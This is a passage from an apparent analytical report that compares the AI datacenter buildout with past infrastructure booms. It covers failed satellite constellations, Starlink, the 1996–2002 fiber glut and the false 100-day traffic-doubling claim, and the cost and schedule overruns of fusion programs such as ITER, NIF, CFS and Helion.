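| Iridium | 66 in service | $5 billion spent | Opened in 1998, bankrupt in 1999 |
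| ICO | 10 planned, plus spares | $3 billion raised | Bankrupt in August 1999, before opening |
| Globalstar | 48 in service | $4 billion spent | Opened around the end of 1999, bankrupt in February 2002 |
| Teledesic | 840 planned, later 288 | $9 billion planned, mostly never spent | Stopped work in 2002 after launching one test satellite |
| OneWeb | About 650 planned, 74 in orbit at bankruptcy | $3.4 billion raised | Bankrupt in March 2020, before opening |

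All five failed their first investors. Three ran out of money before they had a service to sell, so weak demand did not directly cause every failure. New owners later got some use from what was left. The British government and the Indian company Bharti bought OneWeb for about $1 billion and completed its network, and Globalstar is still in business.

Five failures out of five don't establish a base rate of 100 percent, because the sample is tiny and the failures weren't independent. The first four companies raised money from the same investors in the same boom. Satellite Today (1999) reported in August that Iridium's troubles were making it much harder for ICO to raise about $1 billion, and ICO filed for bankruptcy before the month ended. The AI buildout has a similar weakness, since a default by one large borrower could raise borrowing costs for the others, regardless of how their own projects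 were doing.

### Building in stages

Staged deployment means building in steps, so that each later step can wait for evidence of demand. Suppose a company can either build a whole network today for $5 billion, or build a first stage for $3 billion and decide in three years whether to add a second for another $3 billion. Building both stages would cost $1 billion more than building everything at once. The company thinks it has an even chance of needing the second stage, and it discounts future costs at 10 percent a year.

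At that rate, $3 billion in three years is equivalent to about $2.25 billion today. The expected cost of the staged plan is:

3 + (0.5 × 2.25) = $4.13 billion

That is about 17 percent less than $5 billion. Staging costs 5 percent more than building everything at once if demand is high, and 40 percent less if demand is low. Staging has the lower expected cost unless the company is at least 89 percent sure it will need the second stage.

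Staging saves money only if the first stage is small. If the company needs $4.5 billion to offer any service and $1.5 billion to expand, the expected cost rises to $5.06 billion and staging no longer saves money. Iridium was close to this position because it needed most of its satellites to provide continuous coverage. The example also leaves out revenue. A company that starts small may lose customers to a rival with more capacity, which is a serious objection to staging in a race like the one among AI developers.

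In a 2003 MIT thesis, *Enhancing the economics of satellite constellations via staged deployment and orbital reconfiguration*, Chaize looked for a way to make the first stage of deployment smaller. A satellite in a higher orbit covers more of the earth, so an operator can serve the whole globe with fewer of them, though each handles less traffic. If demand grows, the operator launches more satellites and moves the existing ones into new orbits. The satellites must carry extra fuel for this from the start, even if they never move. The fuel gives the operator what finance calls an option, a right to expand without any obligation to do so.

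Chaize found savings of about 30 percent in lifetime cost, before subtracting the price of the fuel and other preparations. In a later paper, de Weck and colleagues estimated savings of up to 20 percent. Another approach avoids moving satellites by expanding one region at a time. *Optimization of Satellite Constellation Deployment Strategy Considering Uncertain Areas of Interest* (Lee, 2018) modeled a network that covers Japan first and then adds the United States, Europe or India, depending on where demand grows. This also cost less on average than building for the whole world at once.

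Anderson, Cardin and Grogan (2022), in *Design and analysis of flexible multi-layer staged deployment for satellite mega-constellations*, applied staged deployment to satellite internet. They simulated 10,000 possible paths for demand over ten years, starting from 50,000 subscribers and following a trend toward 15 million with random swings. The traditional design had room for all 15 million from the first day, while the staged design grew each time demand exceeded its capacity. The staged design's expected lifetime cost was 22.9 percent lower than the traditional design's when all the satellites shared one altitude, and 42.8 percent lower when the operator could add satellites at new altitudes and leave the old ones where they were.

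These savings are probably too high for a real operator. The traditional design in the comparison is extravagant, with capacity for 300 times the initial number of subscribers. Some of the saving would arise even if demand were perfectly predictable, because the staged operator pays later. The simulation also adds capacity as soon as it is needed, whereas satellites take time to build and launch. And the 22.9 percent doesn't independently confirm the earlier 20 percent, because Anderson and colleagues chose their cost for moving satellites partly to match that result. With that cost raised from 22 to 50 percent of the satellites' production cost, single-altitude staging became 4.9 percent more expensive than the traditional design.

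Building the network in stages might have reduced Iridium's losses, but it would hardly have made the company profitable. A 22.9 percent saving would have cut the cost from $5 billion to about $3.9 billion, or $70,000 for each of the 55,000 subscribers. Iridium's saving would have been larger than average, because demand was so low that the operator would never have built the later stages. But even a $1 billion network would have cost $18,000 per subscriber.

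### Why Starlink survived

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is the main counterexample. SpaceX reported more than 9 million customers in December 2025, and Quilty Space, a research firm, had projected revenue of about $11.8 billion for that year. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said in November 2023 that Starlink had reached break-even cash flow, meaning that it brought in at least as much cash as it used. That is a lesser achievement than earning back the original investment, but none of the five companies in the table managed it under its first owners.

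Starlink still fell well short of an early forecast. In January 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that internal SpaceX documents projected more than 40 million subscribers and $30 billion in revenue by 2025. Starlink had less than a quarter of the projected subscribers and about 40 percent of the projected revenue. SpaceX could afford that shortfall, so Starlink's success doesn't show that the company forecast demand better than Motorola did.

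One reason is the cost of launching satellites. SpaceX launches its Starlink satellites on its own partly reusable rockets, so it pays what a launch costs rather than the price an outside customer would pay. It can also use flights for Starlink that it would otherwise have had to sell.

Starlink could also start service while it was still small. SpaceX had applied to operate 4,425 satellites, but it began a public trial in October 2020 with fewer than 1,000, mostly for customers in the northern United States and southern Canada, where the satellites' paths bunch together. Those customers provided revenue and experience while the company was still building. Satellite production was repetitive, like the construction of the solar farms that do so well in Flyvbjerg's data, and SpaceX could make later satellites better than earlier ones. Amazon planned its rival network, Kuiper, in five stages.

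Apart from Starlink, SpaceX also earned money from launches and government contracts, and it repeatedly sold shares to private investors. Starlink took about three years from its public trial to reach break-even cash flow, while Iridium's banks first tested its subscriber numbers after five months. OneWeb is the closest comparison because it built small internet satellites in the same years. But it bought its launches from others and depended on outside investors, mainly SoftBank, and it went bankrupt when it couldn't raise more money. Comparing two companies can't separate the effect of cheap launches from that of a well-funded parent company, but it suggests that newer satellite technology alone was not enough to avoid bankruptcy.

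Starlink also entered a market where millions of households already paid for internet service, and many in rural areas had only slow connections. Iridium, by contrast, had to persuade travelers to pay several dollars a minute for a phone that worked best outdoors.

AI campuses resemble Starlink more than Iridium in that they can be built in stages. A developer can fill one building with chips and rent them out before deciding whether to equip the next, and since chips make up much of the cost, it can postpone a large part of the spending. But a company that has already contracted to buy power and chips for a full gigawatt has given up most of this benefit, even if its buildings open one at a time. Amazon or Microsoft could fund a half-empty campus for several years, as SpaceX funded Starlink, but a smaller company that borrows to buy chips and rent them out may have only as long as its lenders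 allow.

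## The long-distance fiber glut of 1996 to 2002

Most of the companies that laid long-distance optical fiber across the United States in the late 1990s went bankrupt despite plenty of demand. Internet traffic roughly doubled every year, but they had built for much faster growth, and so had their competitors. Iridium, by contrast, failed because few people wanted its phones. The dot-com bubble of the same years involved little real investment, as the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko explains in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, but the telecom companies spent tens of billions of dollars on physical networks.

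To build a fiber route, a company secures a right of way, often along a railroad or highway, and buries pipes called conduits. It pulls a cable of many glass strands through a conduit, then installs lasers and other equipment to send data. Engineers call this last step lighting the fiber, and they call a strand without the equipment dark fiber.

### Where the 100-day figure came from

In 1995 and 1996, web browsers and flat monthly prices brought the general public onto the Internet. According to Coffman and Odlyzko's *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998), traffic in the United States grew about 100-fold in those two years, which means it doubled about every 110 days. In 1997 growth fell back to about 100 percent a year, its rate in the early 1990s.

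The claim that traffic was still doubling every 100 days came from the telecom company WorldCom. Its subsidiary UUNET ran one of the largest Internet backbones, the long-distance links that join local networks. Laser Focus World's *an unsolved mystery* reports that a trade association traced the claim to a February 1997 WorldCom press release. That year, a paper from the software company Inktomi attributed the estimate to UUNET's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell.

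In April 1998, 14 months after the figure appeared in a company's press release, the U.S. Department of Commerce published it in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, citing the Inktomi paper. The report credited UUNET on page 8 but stated the figure as fact in the introduction. The Associated Press then attributed the figure to the government.

WorldCom later argued that the figure was for the capacity of UUNET's network, not the traffic on it. *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*, Dreazen's 2002 article in the Wall Street Journal, quotes a WorldCom executive who called the figure an honest description of what customers were ordering. Odlyzko largely accepts that UUNET's leaders were talking about their own capacity. His 2010 message to a network engineers' mailing list, *off-topic*, describes a 1998 conference at which a questioner asked WorldCom's John Sidgmore about traffic.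 Sidgmore answered about capacity, and apparently neither man noticed the mismatch.

This defense doesn't cover everything UUNET's executives said. In September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, told the Washington Post that Internet "usage" had doubled every three months for five years. A few months later, according to Odlyzko, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold.

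### Why nobody corrected it

Until the end of 1994, the National Science Foundation paid for the Internet's American backbone and measured its traffic. Private carriers then took over, and each could count only what crossed its own network. As a monopoly, AT&T had published telephone traffic data because it needed regulators to approve its expansion plans. Hecht explains in *Telecommunications Bubble Pumps Up the Optical Fiber Communications Conference* that competing carriers kept such data secret after the government broke up AT&T in 1984.

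Regulators didn't supply the missing data. The Federal Communications Commission stopped publishing its annual survey of long-distance fiber after 1998, just as investment took off. In April 1998, the Economic Policy Institute (1998) complained that WorldCom and MCI, which wanted to merge, had not provided adequate data on their shares of the Internet.

Outsiders couldn't add up total backbone traffic, but they could make a reasonable estimate. Coffman and Odlyzko started with the traffic volumes published by the public exchange points, where carriers passed traffic to one another. They assumed that about 30 percent of backbone traffic went through these points and arrived at about 4,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997. The 30 percent was partly guesswork. An error in it would change the estimated level of traffic but have much less effect on the growth rate, because traffic at the exchange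 points was only about doubling each year.

A simpler check needed no traffic data after 1994. In *Internet growth*, Odlyzko calculated that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000 would have multiplied traffic by almost 17 million. Even with 500 million people online, each would have had to average about 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second.

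Many engineers at the large carriers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They could see how much traffic other networks exchanged with theirs, and equipment suppliers told them about deliveries. When Odlyzko asked them in 2010, several said they had kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession. The claim was also useful to them, because managers who believed it didn't look closely at requests for more equipment. The carrier Genuity decided not to contradict the claim in public for fear that people would think the company was losing market share.

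Odlyzko saw the same thing at his own employer, AT&T. At the end of 2000, managers of its Internet service were telling customers that Internet traffic grew tenfold each year. When he persuaded them that it was only doubling, many seemed disappointed. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was rising, but appearing to fall behind had helped the managers get money from head office.

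### Five times the fiber, 500 times the capacity

In a December 2002 talk, *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*, Odlyzko compared supply and demand in the United States between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001. The mileage of long-distance fiber grew about 5-fold. The amount of data that one fiber could carry grew about 100-fold because of wavelength-division multiplexing, which sends many colors of light down one strand, each carrying its own data. Total potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew about 4-fold.

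Demand grew much less than Internet traffic because the Internet was still a small part of the long-distance network. The table compounds Odlyzko's growth rates over four years, starting from his shares of network bandwidth at the end of 1997, with the total set at 100. Private lines are circuits that companies lease for their own data.

| Type of use | End of 1997 | Growth per year | End of 2001 |
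|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | 45 | 10% | 66 |
| Private lines and similar services | 45 | 40% | 173 |
| Internet | 10 | 100% | 160 |
| Total | 100 | | 399 |

The total matches Odlyzko's figure of about 4 times. With the 1998 paper's lower growth rates for voice and private lines, the total would have roughly tripled. If Internet traffic really had doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold in four years, and total demand about 2,500-fold. A planner who believed that claim would have thought a 500-fold increase in capacity too small.

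Technical progress caused most of the glut. Fiber grew fivefold while demand grew fourfold, which would have left only a modest surplus with 1997 equipment. But new equipment allowed the fiber already in the ground in 1997 to carry up to 100 times as much data, so on these averages the country needed no new long-distance fiber. Demand on some routes grew faster than the average, though, and older fiber didn't always suit the newest equipment. AI datacenters face a similar risk if better software and chips let companies do the same work with far fewer machines.

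The 500-fold figure overstates how much money the carriers wasted, because it counts potential capacity, which costs little until somebody buys the equipment to light the fiber. Digging and rights of way cost far more than glass, so it made sense to lay cables with up to 432 strands and leave spare conduits beside them. Dreazen reports that only 2.7 percent of installed fiber was in use in 2002, but much of the rest was laid at little extra cost to avoid digging again later.

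Even so, the surplus was enormous. Odlyzko estimated that traffic on all American Internet backbones averaged about 300 gigabits per second in late 2002, less than half of what a single fiber with the best equipment could carry. One fiber could not have carried it all, because the traffic was going to different cities and needed spare capacity for peaks. But around 40 companies were running Internet backbones, many along the same routes.

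Some analysts still doubted that there was a glut. *As fiber optics companies fall, analysts question if glut to blame* (Fordahl, 2002) reports their view that most routes between major cities were filling up quickly. *Is too much fiber not enough?* (Hardy, 2002) reports that manufacturers and their trade association were predicting a shortage as late as May 2002. A carrier could run short of lit channels on a busy route while most of the strands in the same cable stayed dark, in which case it had to buy more equipment but didn't need another cable.

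Wall Street also argued that cheap capacity would create its own demand. Jack Grubman, a telecom analyst at Salomon Smith Barney, wrote in 1998 that "no matter how much bandwidth is available, it will get used". Odlyzko tested this on the link between the Swiss academic network and the United States. The network tripled the badly congested link's capacity at the end of 1998, but traffic grew faster than usual only briefly. From 1996 to 2001, capacity grew 165 percent a year and traffic a steady 88 percent. Results from one academic network may not apply to paying customers, but most of those customers couldn't have used much more long-distance capacity, because they still reached the Internet through slow telephone lines.

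### Debt, prices and bankruptcies

The number of national fiber networks rose from four in the early 1990s to 19 in 2001. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, found that many of these networks consisted largely of space that their owners had swapped or leased in one another's conduits and cables, usually for 20 years. Three entrants (Qwest, Level 3 and Williams) did most of the new digging, along with AT&T and WorldCom, which were extending older networks. Hogendorn concludes that the swaps and leases were excessive but the physical building was not. However, that conclusion is about the length of the routes, and a company could still install far more fiber along a reasonable route than it would ever use.

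Estimates of the money involved vary widely because they measure different things:

- Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported in June 2001 that companies had spent $35 billion in two years to lay 100 million miles of fiber around the world.
- Mark Bruneau, a Boston consultant, compared American carriers' capital spending from 1997 to 2002 with what traffic growth had warranted, and found an excess of at least $70 billion. A company notice on Mondaq, *FNUSA publishes report on the $70 billion fiber optic mistake*, quotes this estimate from the Boston Globe.
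- Hecht quotes a speaker at a 2001 industry forum who put the dubious loans for new fiber at some $250 billion.

Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65 percent a year in the two years before September 2002, according to Dreazen, so capacity that had sold for $100 then sold for about $12. A carrier that doubled the volume it sold each year would have sold four times as much after two years but taken in about half as much money (4 × 0.1225 = 0.49), while its interest payments stayed the same. The industry's total revenue was still rising, however, as Odlyzko points out in *What caused the telecom crash*, so customers were not abandoning telecom services.

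Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12 billion of debt. Its business plan had correctly assumed that traffic would about double each year, as Odlyzko learned while consulting on lawsuits after the crash (*The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, 2023). But the company wrongly expected rivals to struggle to get undersea fiber, cable-laying ships and permits. Competitors who believed in much faster growth got all three and drove prices down, and Global Crossing made matters worse by expanding on land. A developer of AI datacenters could likewise be right about demand and still lose money if its rivals build too much.

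WorldCom's bankruptcy in July 2002 was then the largest in American history, but it is weaker evidence of overbuilding because the company collapsed after revealing an accounting fraud that eventually came to about $11 billion. Most of the long-haul data carriers also filed for bankruptcy, including 360networks and XO Communications. Level 3 survived with the help of $500 million from a group led by Warren Buffett, after its shares had lost more than 95 percent of their value.

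Bankruptcy didn't remove the surplus fiber. Hogendorn compares fiber-route owners with American railroads in the 1880s. A failed railroad had no other use for its track, so it shed some of its debt and kept competing. Dreazen warned in 2002 that carriers leaving bankruptcy could undercut rivals still paying interest. The new owner of a failed AI campus could undercut its rivals in the same way.

The companies that supplied the carriers fared as badly. JDS Uniphase, which made optical components, was worth $181 billion at its peak in the summer of 2000. It later wrote off nearly $50 billion on companies it had bought and cut more than half its staff. Shares in Nortel, which made network equipment, lost about 93% of their value in a year. Suppliers' sales depended on how fast carriers were expanding their networks, so sales collapsed when the expansion stopped, even though traffic kept rising.

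### Uncertainty or folly?

Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, take a more forgiving view of the boom in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*. They argue that it makes sense only in light of changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast. The main regulatory change was the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local telephone service to competition and set terms on which the regional telephone companies could sell long-distance service. New carriers would need long-distance capacity, but nobody knew how many would succeed or whose network they would use.

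Scott Cleland, who ran an investment research firm, blamed the government more directly. In his testimony to a House subcommittee, *Global Crossing's Bankruptcy* (Cleland 2002), he called the government's competition policies "anti-profit, anti-investment" and said they had helped fuel unrealistic expectations. Competition policy can help explain why so many companies entered the market, but it doesn't explain well why they believed in growth of 1,000 percent a year.

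Uncertainty is a good defense of an investor whose forecast was reasonable when it was made. Odlyzko says that Internet traffic doubled each year, by which he means growth of 70 to 150 percent. At those rates, total demand would have grown 3 to 6 times over four years, with the other rates in the table unchanged. RHK, a consulting firm, estimated Internet growth at about 200 percent a year, which would have raised total demand about 10 times. A company could honestly have built for any of these increases, but none of them is close to 500 times.

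The pace of technical progress was harder to predict, but the carriers had some warning. Hecht describes an industry conference in February 1998 at which Bell Labs reported sending 100 channels of 10 gigabits per second down one fiber for 400 kilometers. The busiest commercial fibers had carried 2.5 gigabits per second in the mid-1990s. Carriers couldn't know whether or when the laboratory result would lead to a product, but anyone planning a network after that had good reason to ask what would happen to prices if it did.

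The uncertainty defense therefore works for a company like Global Crossing, which forecast demand soundly but misjudged its competitors. It is much less convincing for those still relying on the 100-day claim in 2000. Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate had been public for two years by then, yet James Crowe, the head of Level 3, still told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months and that the supply of fiber couldn't possibly keep up.

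### What became of the fiber

Defenders of the AI buildout often say that the fiber proved useful in the end. In *Seeing Double*, a Richmond Fed commentary, O'Trakoun (2025) writes that demand eventually caught up with supply, so the investment "did not go to waste", but gives no figures for how much of the fiber the carriers later lit.

Odlyzko's impression, from talking to people in the industry, is that much of the fiber laid around 2000 was never lit. By the time carriers needed more capacity, manufacturers were selling better fiber. Carriers had commonly buried four conduits and pulled cable through only one, and in at least some cases they later ran the new fiber through the empty ones. Odlyzko asks for real data to check this impression, even from one large carrier. The account is more specific than the claim that nothing went to waste, and it fits the economics of construction, since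 the trench was the expensive part and remained usable.

Even fiber that came into use may have done so too late for its investors. Potential capacity grew 125 times as much as demand between 1997 and 2001. If total demand had kept doubling each year, closing that gap would have taken about seven years. At 40 percent annual growth, the low end of what the Internet pioneer Vint Cerf expected for 2003, it would have taken about 14. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar of profit that arrives seven years late is worth 51 cents, and one 14 years late is worth 26. Further improvements in transmission would have lengthened the wait.

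Society can gain from a network even when its investors lose money. When a carrier sells capacity below cost, its customers gain the difference, but fiber that is never lit is a loss to both investors and society. Odlyzko estimated in 2002 that backbone capacity for a home broadband user cost only about $3 a month, which left room for later services that moved a great deal of data. If a network costs $1 billion and sells for $100 million in bankruptcy, its investors lose $900 million. The country still gains if the network's value to its users over its life, after running costs, is more than $1 billion.

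The glut only partly explains why bandwidth became cheap. Most of the extra capacity came from better equipment, which would also have worked on the older fiber. The new carriers contributed mainly by competing on price, which gave customers the benefit of that equipment sooner than the established companies might have.

The most expensive part of a fiber route kept its value, which is encouraging for AI investors. An AI campus offers less of this protection, because most of its cost is in short-lived computing equipment.

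## Fusion programs: ITER, the National Ignition Facility and private reactors

Iridium and the fiber carriers built networks that worked but earned too little. Fusion programs miss their targets earlier, while engineers are still trying to make the machines work and before anyone knows whether customers will pay for the result. Their record therefore reflects technical and organizational trouble, not weak demand.

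Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. Most programs use deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and heat them to about 100 million degrees Celsius or more. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of separate nuclei and electrons. A tokamak uses magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a doughnut-shaped chamber. Researchers measure progress by the gain, Q, which is the fusion power divided by the heating power that enters the plasma. A machine with a Q above 1 may still use more electricity than it could generate, because Q leaves out the power used by the magnets and cooling systems and the power lost in the heating equipment.

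### ITER

ITER is a tokamak under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. They want it to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating for 400 seconds at a time, with a target Q (the ratio of fusion power to heating power) of at least 10. It is an experiment and won't supply electricity.

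When the members signed their agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the first plasma to come in 2016. A 2010 plan moved the first plasma to 2019, and a 2016 plan moved it to 2025. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) compares the 2016 plan with a new one that the organization proposed in June 2024:

| Milestone | 2016 plan | 2024 plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief low-energy test | 2034, as the start of research |
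| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 |
| Deuterium-tritium operation | 2035 | 2039 |

The size of the delay depends on the milestone. Measured from 2016, first operation will take 18 years instead of nine, an overrun of 100 percent, and deuterium-tritium operation will take 23 years instead of 19, or about 21 percent more. ITER argues that the two plans can't be compared directly, according to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline*. The old first plasma would have carried a current of 100,000 amperes, while the new research phase is meant to reach 15 million. ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, called the old milestone "really rather symbolic", according to Science|Business' *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*.

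This is a reasonable defense of the 2024 plan, since ITER exists to run on deuterium and tritium, and the start of that operation moved by only four years. But it doesn't justify the original forecast, because the members expected to wait ten years for a first plasma and will wait about 28.

ITER's cost overrun is harder to state. Barabaschi said in 2024 that the latest delay would add €5 billion, but Physics World reports that he would not give a total because contributions "in kind" are complex. Europe bears almost half the construction cost, and the other six members bear about 9 percent each. Members contribute mostly finished components and pay their own manufacturers, so there is no single set of accounts. Common estimates before the 2024 revision were around €20 billion. Adding the €5 billion gives roughly five times the original figure, before adjusting for inflation, but this estimate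 is much less reliable than the overruns in Flyvbjerg's table.

Contributions in kind also made the machine harder to build. The vacuum vessel, which holds the plasma, consists of nine sectors made in Europe and South Korea that have to fit together precisely. After delivery, engineers found that the edges of some sectors were misshapen and that cooling pipes on the surrounding heat shields had cracked. ITER had to lift one sector module back out of the assembly pit for repairs. A single owner might have had the same defects, but it could have moved work between factories or changed suppliers more easily than ITER, whose treaty partners choose the suppliers.

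In early 2022 the French nuclear safety authority briefly halted ITER's assembly over concerns about radiation shielding, Physics World reports. The design also kept changing after construction began. The 2024 plan replaces beryllium with tungsten on the wall facing the plasma, adds heating equipment and has engineers test some of the magnet coils at 4 degrees above absolute zero before installing them. The coil tests are a sensible precaution, because a faulty coil is far easier to repair before it is installed.

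ITER's list of the causes of its delays starts with the Covid-19 pandemic, which closed factories and held up shipping and inspections. In a presentation on ITER's behalf, Becoulet put late deliveries first and "unrealistic plans" last. The pandemic can't explain why the dates had already slipped twice before it. ITER also says it had been clear since October 2020 that a first plasma in 2025 was impossible. It proposed a replacement plan almost four years later, so for most of that time its own managers didn't believe the official schedule.

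Assembly has gone better since then. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reports that the sixth of nine sector modules was installed almost six months ahead of schedule. Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양' 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026) reports that workers installed the seventh, which weighs about 1,400 tonnes with its lifting gear, on November 25 and 26, and that the last two should follow by the second quarter of 2027. All the large components for the core of the machine are now on site.

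The nine modules are similar, so this progress fits Flyvbjerg's argument about modularity. It is weaker evidence about the years after 2027, when engineers have to make thousands of different systems work together for the first time. The budget is less settled than the schedule. Barabaschi (2025) writes that ITER's council has signaled approval of the 2024 schedule, but has done so for costs only through 2028, and subject to agreement from the members' governments.

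### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses lasers instead of magnets. Its 192 beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, producing X-rays that crush a fuel capsule a few millimeters across. The US government built the facility mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them.

When construction began in 1997, the Department of Energy expected NIF and its supporting research to cost about $2.1 billion, and the building work to finish in the early 2000s. NIF opened in 2009 at a cost of about $3.5 billion, roughly two-thirds over budget before adjusting for inflation, and took about twice as long to build as planned. The laboratory then aimed to reach ignition by the end of September 2012. In ignition, the fusion reaction heats its own fuel and releases more energy than the lasers deliver.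 The laboratory missed its target by a wide margin, although its computer models had predicted success.

Ignition came ten years later. On December 5, 2022, the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target and fusion released 3.15, a gain of about 1.5. NIF is still the only machine that has produced net fusion energy, as Shankland (2026) acknowledges in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, written for a company that hopes to be next. But NIF is nowhere near being a power plant. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid for that shot, so the fusion energy released was only about 1 percent of the electricity used.

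A project can miss its targets for cost, schedule and performance and still reach its scientific aim. NIF eventually achieved ignition, but an investor who needed that result in 2012 would have been right to give up. The government could keep funding NIF because it expected no revenue and wanted the facility for weapons research anyway, whereas few lenders to an AI company would be as patient.

NIF also avoided cancellation. The United States canceled another fusion machine, the National Compact Stellarator Experiment, after its costs rose far above early estimates that outside reviewers had approved, so nobody can know whether it would have succeeded with ten more years. *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard* (Woodruff, Durham and colleagues, 2026) reports that later reviewers blamed severe underestimates of how hard the new parts would be to make and how much rework and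 checking would be needed.

### What private companies promised

Private fusion companies say they can move faster by building smaller machines under one owner. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which spun out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018, is building a tokamak called SPARC near Boston. Its prototype magnet reached 20 tesla, compared with 12 for ITER's. A stronger field can hold a plasma in less space, and the company says SPARC can be a tenth of ITER's size. Helion, in Washington state, uses magnets to squeeze the fuel in pulses instead of holding a steady plasma. As the hot plasma expands, it pushes back on the magnetic field and drives a current, so the plant wouldn't need a steam turbine.

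The table sets what the two companies announced against their position in the second half of 2026.

| Machine | Announced | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SPARC (CFS), demonstration | Net fusion power in 2025 | About 80 percent built |
| ARC (CFS), power plant | Complete in the early 2030s | Seeking permits, partly funded |
| Polaris (Helion), prototype | Net electricity in 2024 | Has run on deuterium and tritium, but Helion has dropped the "net electricity" goal |
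| Orion (Helion), power plant | Electricity for Microsoft by 2028 | Under construction, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |

The 2025 date for SPARC comes from Physics Today's *Investors flock to MIT fusion spinoff* (2021). Fortune reported in January 2026 that CFS had just installed the first of SPARC's 18 main magnets and expected a first plasma in 2027. By the summer, its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, was describing the machine as "about 80% complete" (Trabish, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round*, 2026). Fusion Energy Base says construction should finish in early to mid 2027. If SPARC then reached net fusion power by the end of that year, it would have taken about six years from the 2021 announcement instead of four. That 50 percent overrun would be close to the average for dams and far smaller than ITER's overrun against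 its original schedule.

That is the hopeful case, because a completed machine may still not perform as intended. Daniel Jassby, a retired Princeton fusion physicist, told Physics Today in 2021 that SPARC was unlikely to use tritium before 2032. He pointed out that the only two machines to have used it had first run for ten years on ordinary hydrogen and deuterium. Helion has since weakened this argument by running Polaris on deuterium and tritium less than five years after raising the money to complete it, though Polaris is a very different kind of machine.

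SPARC's cost is as uncertain as ITER's, in this case because public figures don't separate it from CFS's other spending. CFS estimated in 2018 that SPARC would cost $400 million and has since raised about $4 billion. The most recent $1 billion is for ARC, and some of the rest paid for other things, such as a magnet factory.

Helion's slipping dates are easier to miss because the company has also changed its goal. Helion (2021) announced that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity in 2024, generating more than it used. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found that the goal is now only "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which a machine could do while consuming far more than it produced. Helion said the old term was poorly defined and caused confusion. Its new milestone is easier than the one it replaced, unlike ITER's, which is harder.

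Helion has hedged on its power plant too. Its 2023 contract with Microsoft is for 50 megawatts, and New Atlas' *Helion has $1 billion and 3 years to figure out fusion-powered energy* reports that Helion faces financial penalties if it fails to supply electricity on time. In *The world's first fusion power plant*, Helion now promises "initial operations" in 2028 but doesn't define the term. Jackie Siebens, the company's public affairs director, told a conference in 2026 that the plant would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. According to Siebens, the contract requires the plant, called Orion, to be connected to the grid and start operating by the end of 2028. Whether it also has to supply electricity by then is unclear, so Helion might meet the deadline with a plant that produces very little. Scientific American's *Helion Energy wants to build fusion power on a start-up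 timeline* gives the company's date for electricity as 2029.

Some physicists doubt that the design can work. The dispute is largely about how much energy Helion can recover from each pulse. Suppose a pulse starts with 100 units of stored electricity. If the machine recovers 95, fusion has to add more than 5 units for a net gain, but if it recovers 80, fusion has to add more than 20. The plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to cover its losses. Helion's plan also requires the fuel nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner, another plasma physicist, found that they probably can't. Helion replies that it can recover electricity much more efficiently than older estimates assume and finish each pulse before the nuclei cool. A measurement of net electricity from Polaris would do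 much to settle the dispute, so the change of goal is more worrying than a delay of a year or two.

Investors have stayed enthusiastic. Helion raised another $465 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $15.5 billion. The company says Polaris has reached plasma temperatures above 150 million degrees. Much of the interest comes from the companies building AI datacenters. Nvidia and Google have invested in CFS, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, led Helion's 2021 funding round. Google has also agreed to buy 200 megawatts from CFS, according to the investment research firm Sacra. That would be about half the output of ARC, which World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* puts at about 400 megawatts.

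These contracts suggest that fusion companies would find customers, but they don't make the machines any more likely to work, and they are weak evidence of a wider market. Industry forecasts that Woodruff and colleagues reviewed put electricity from the first commercial plants at $150 to $200 per megawatt-hour, falling to between $60 and $100 only after companies have built many more. A datacenter owner who needs power quickly may pay the higher price, but most utilities would not. An owner who needs power in 2028, though, would be unwise to depend on either company.

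### A reference class for a plant nobody has built

Reference class forecasting relies on data from finished projects, and nobody has finished a fusion power plant. The British government's STEP program, which plans to build a prototype plant in Nottinghamshire, instead uses a mixed reference class. According to Woodruff and colleagues, the class combines nuclear fission plants, large scientific facilities (ITER, the CERN particle physics laboratory and the European Spallation Source), space missions and major transport projects. The planners can adjust the cost estimate to give a 50, 70 or 80 percent chance of staying within budget.

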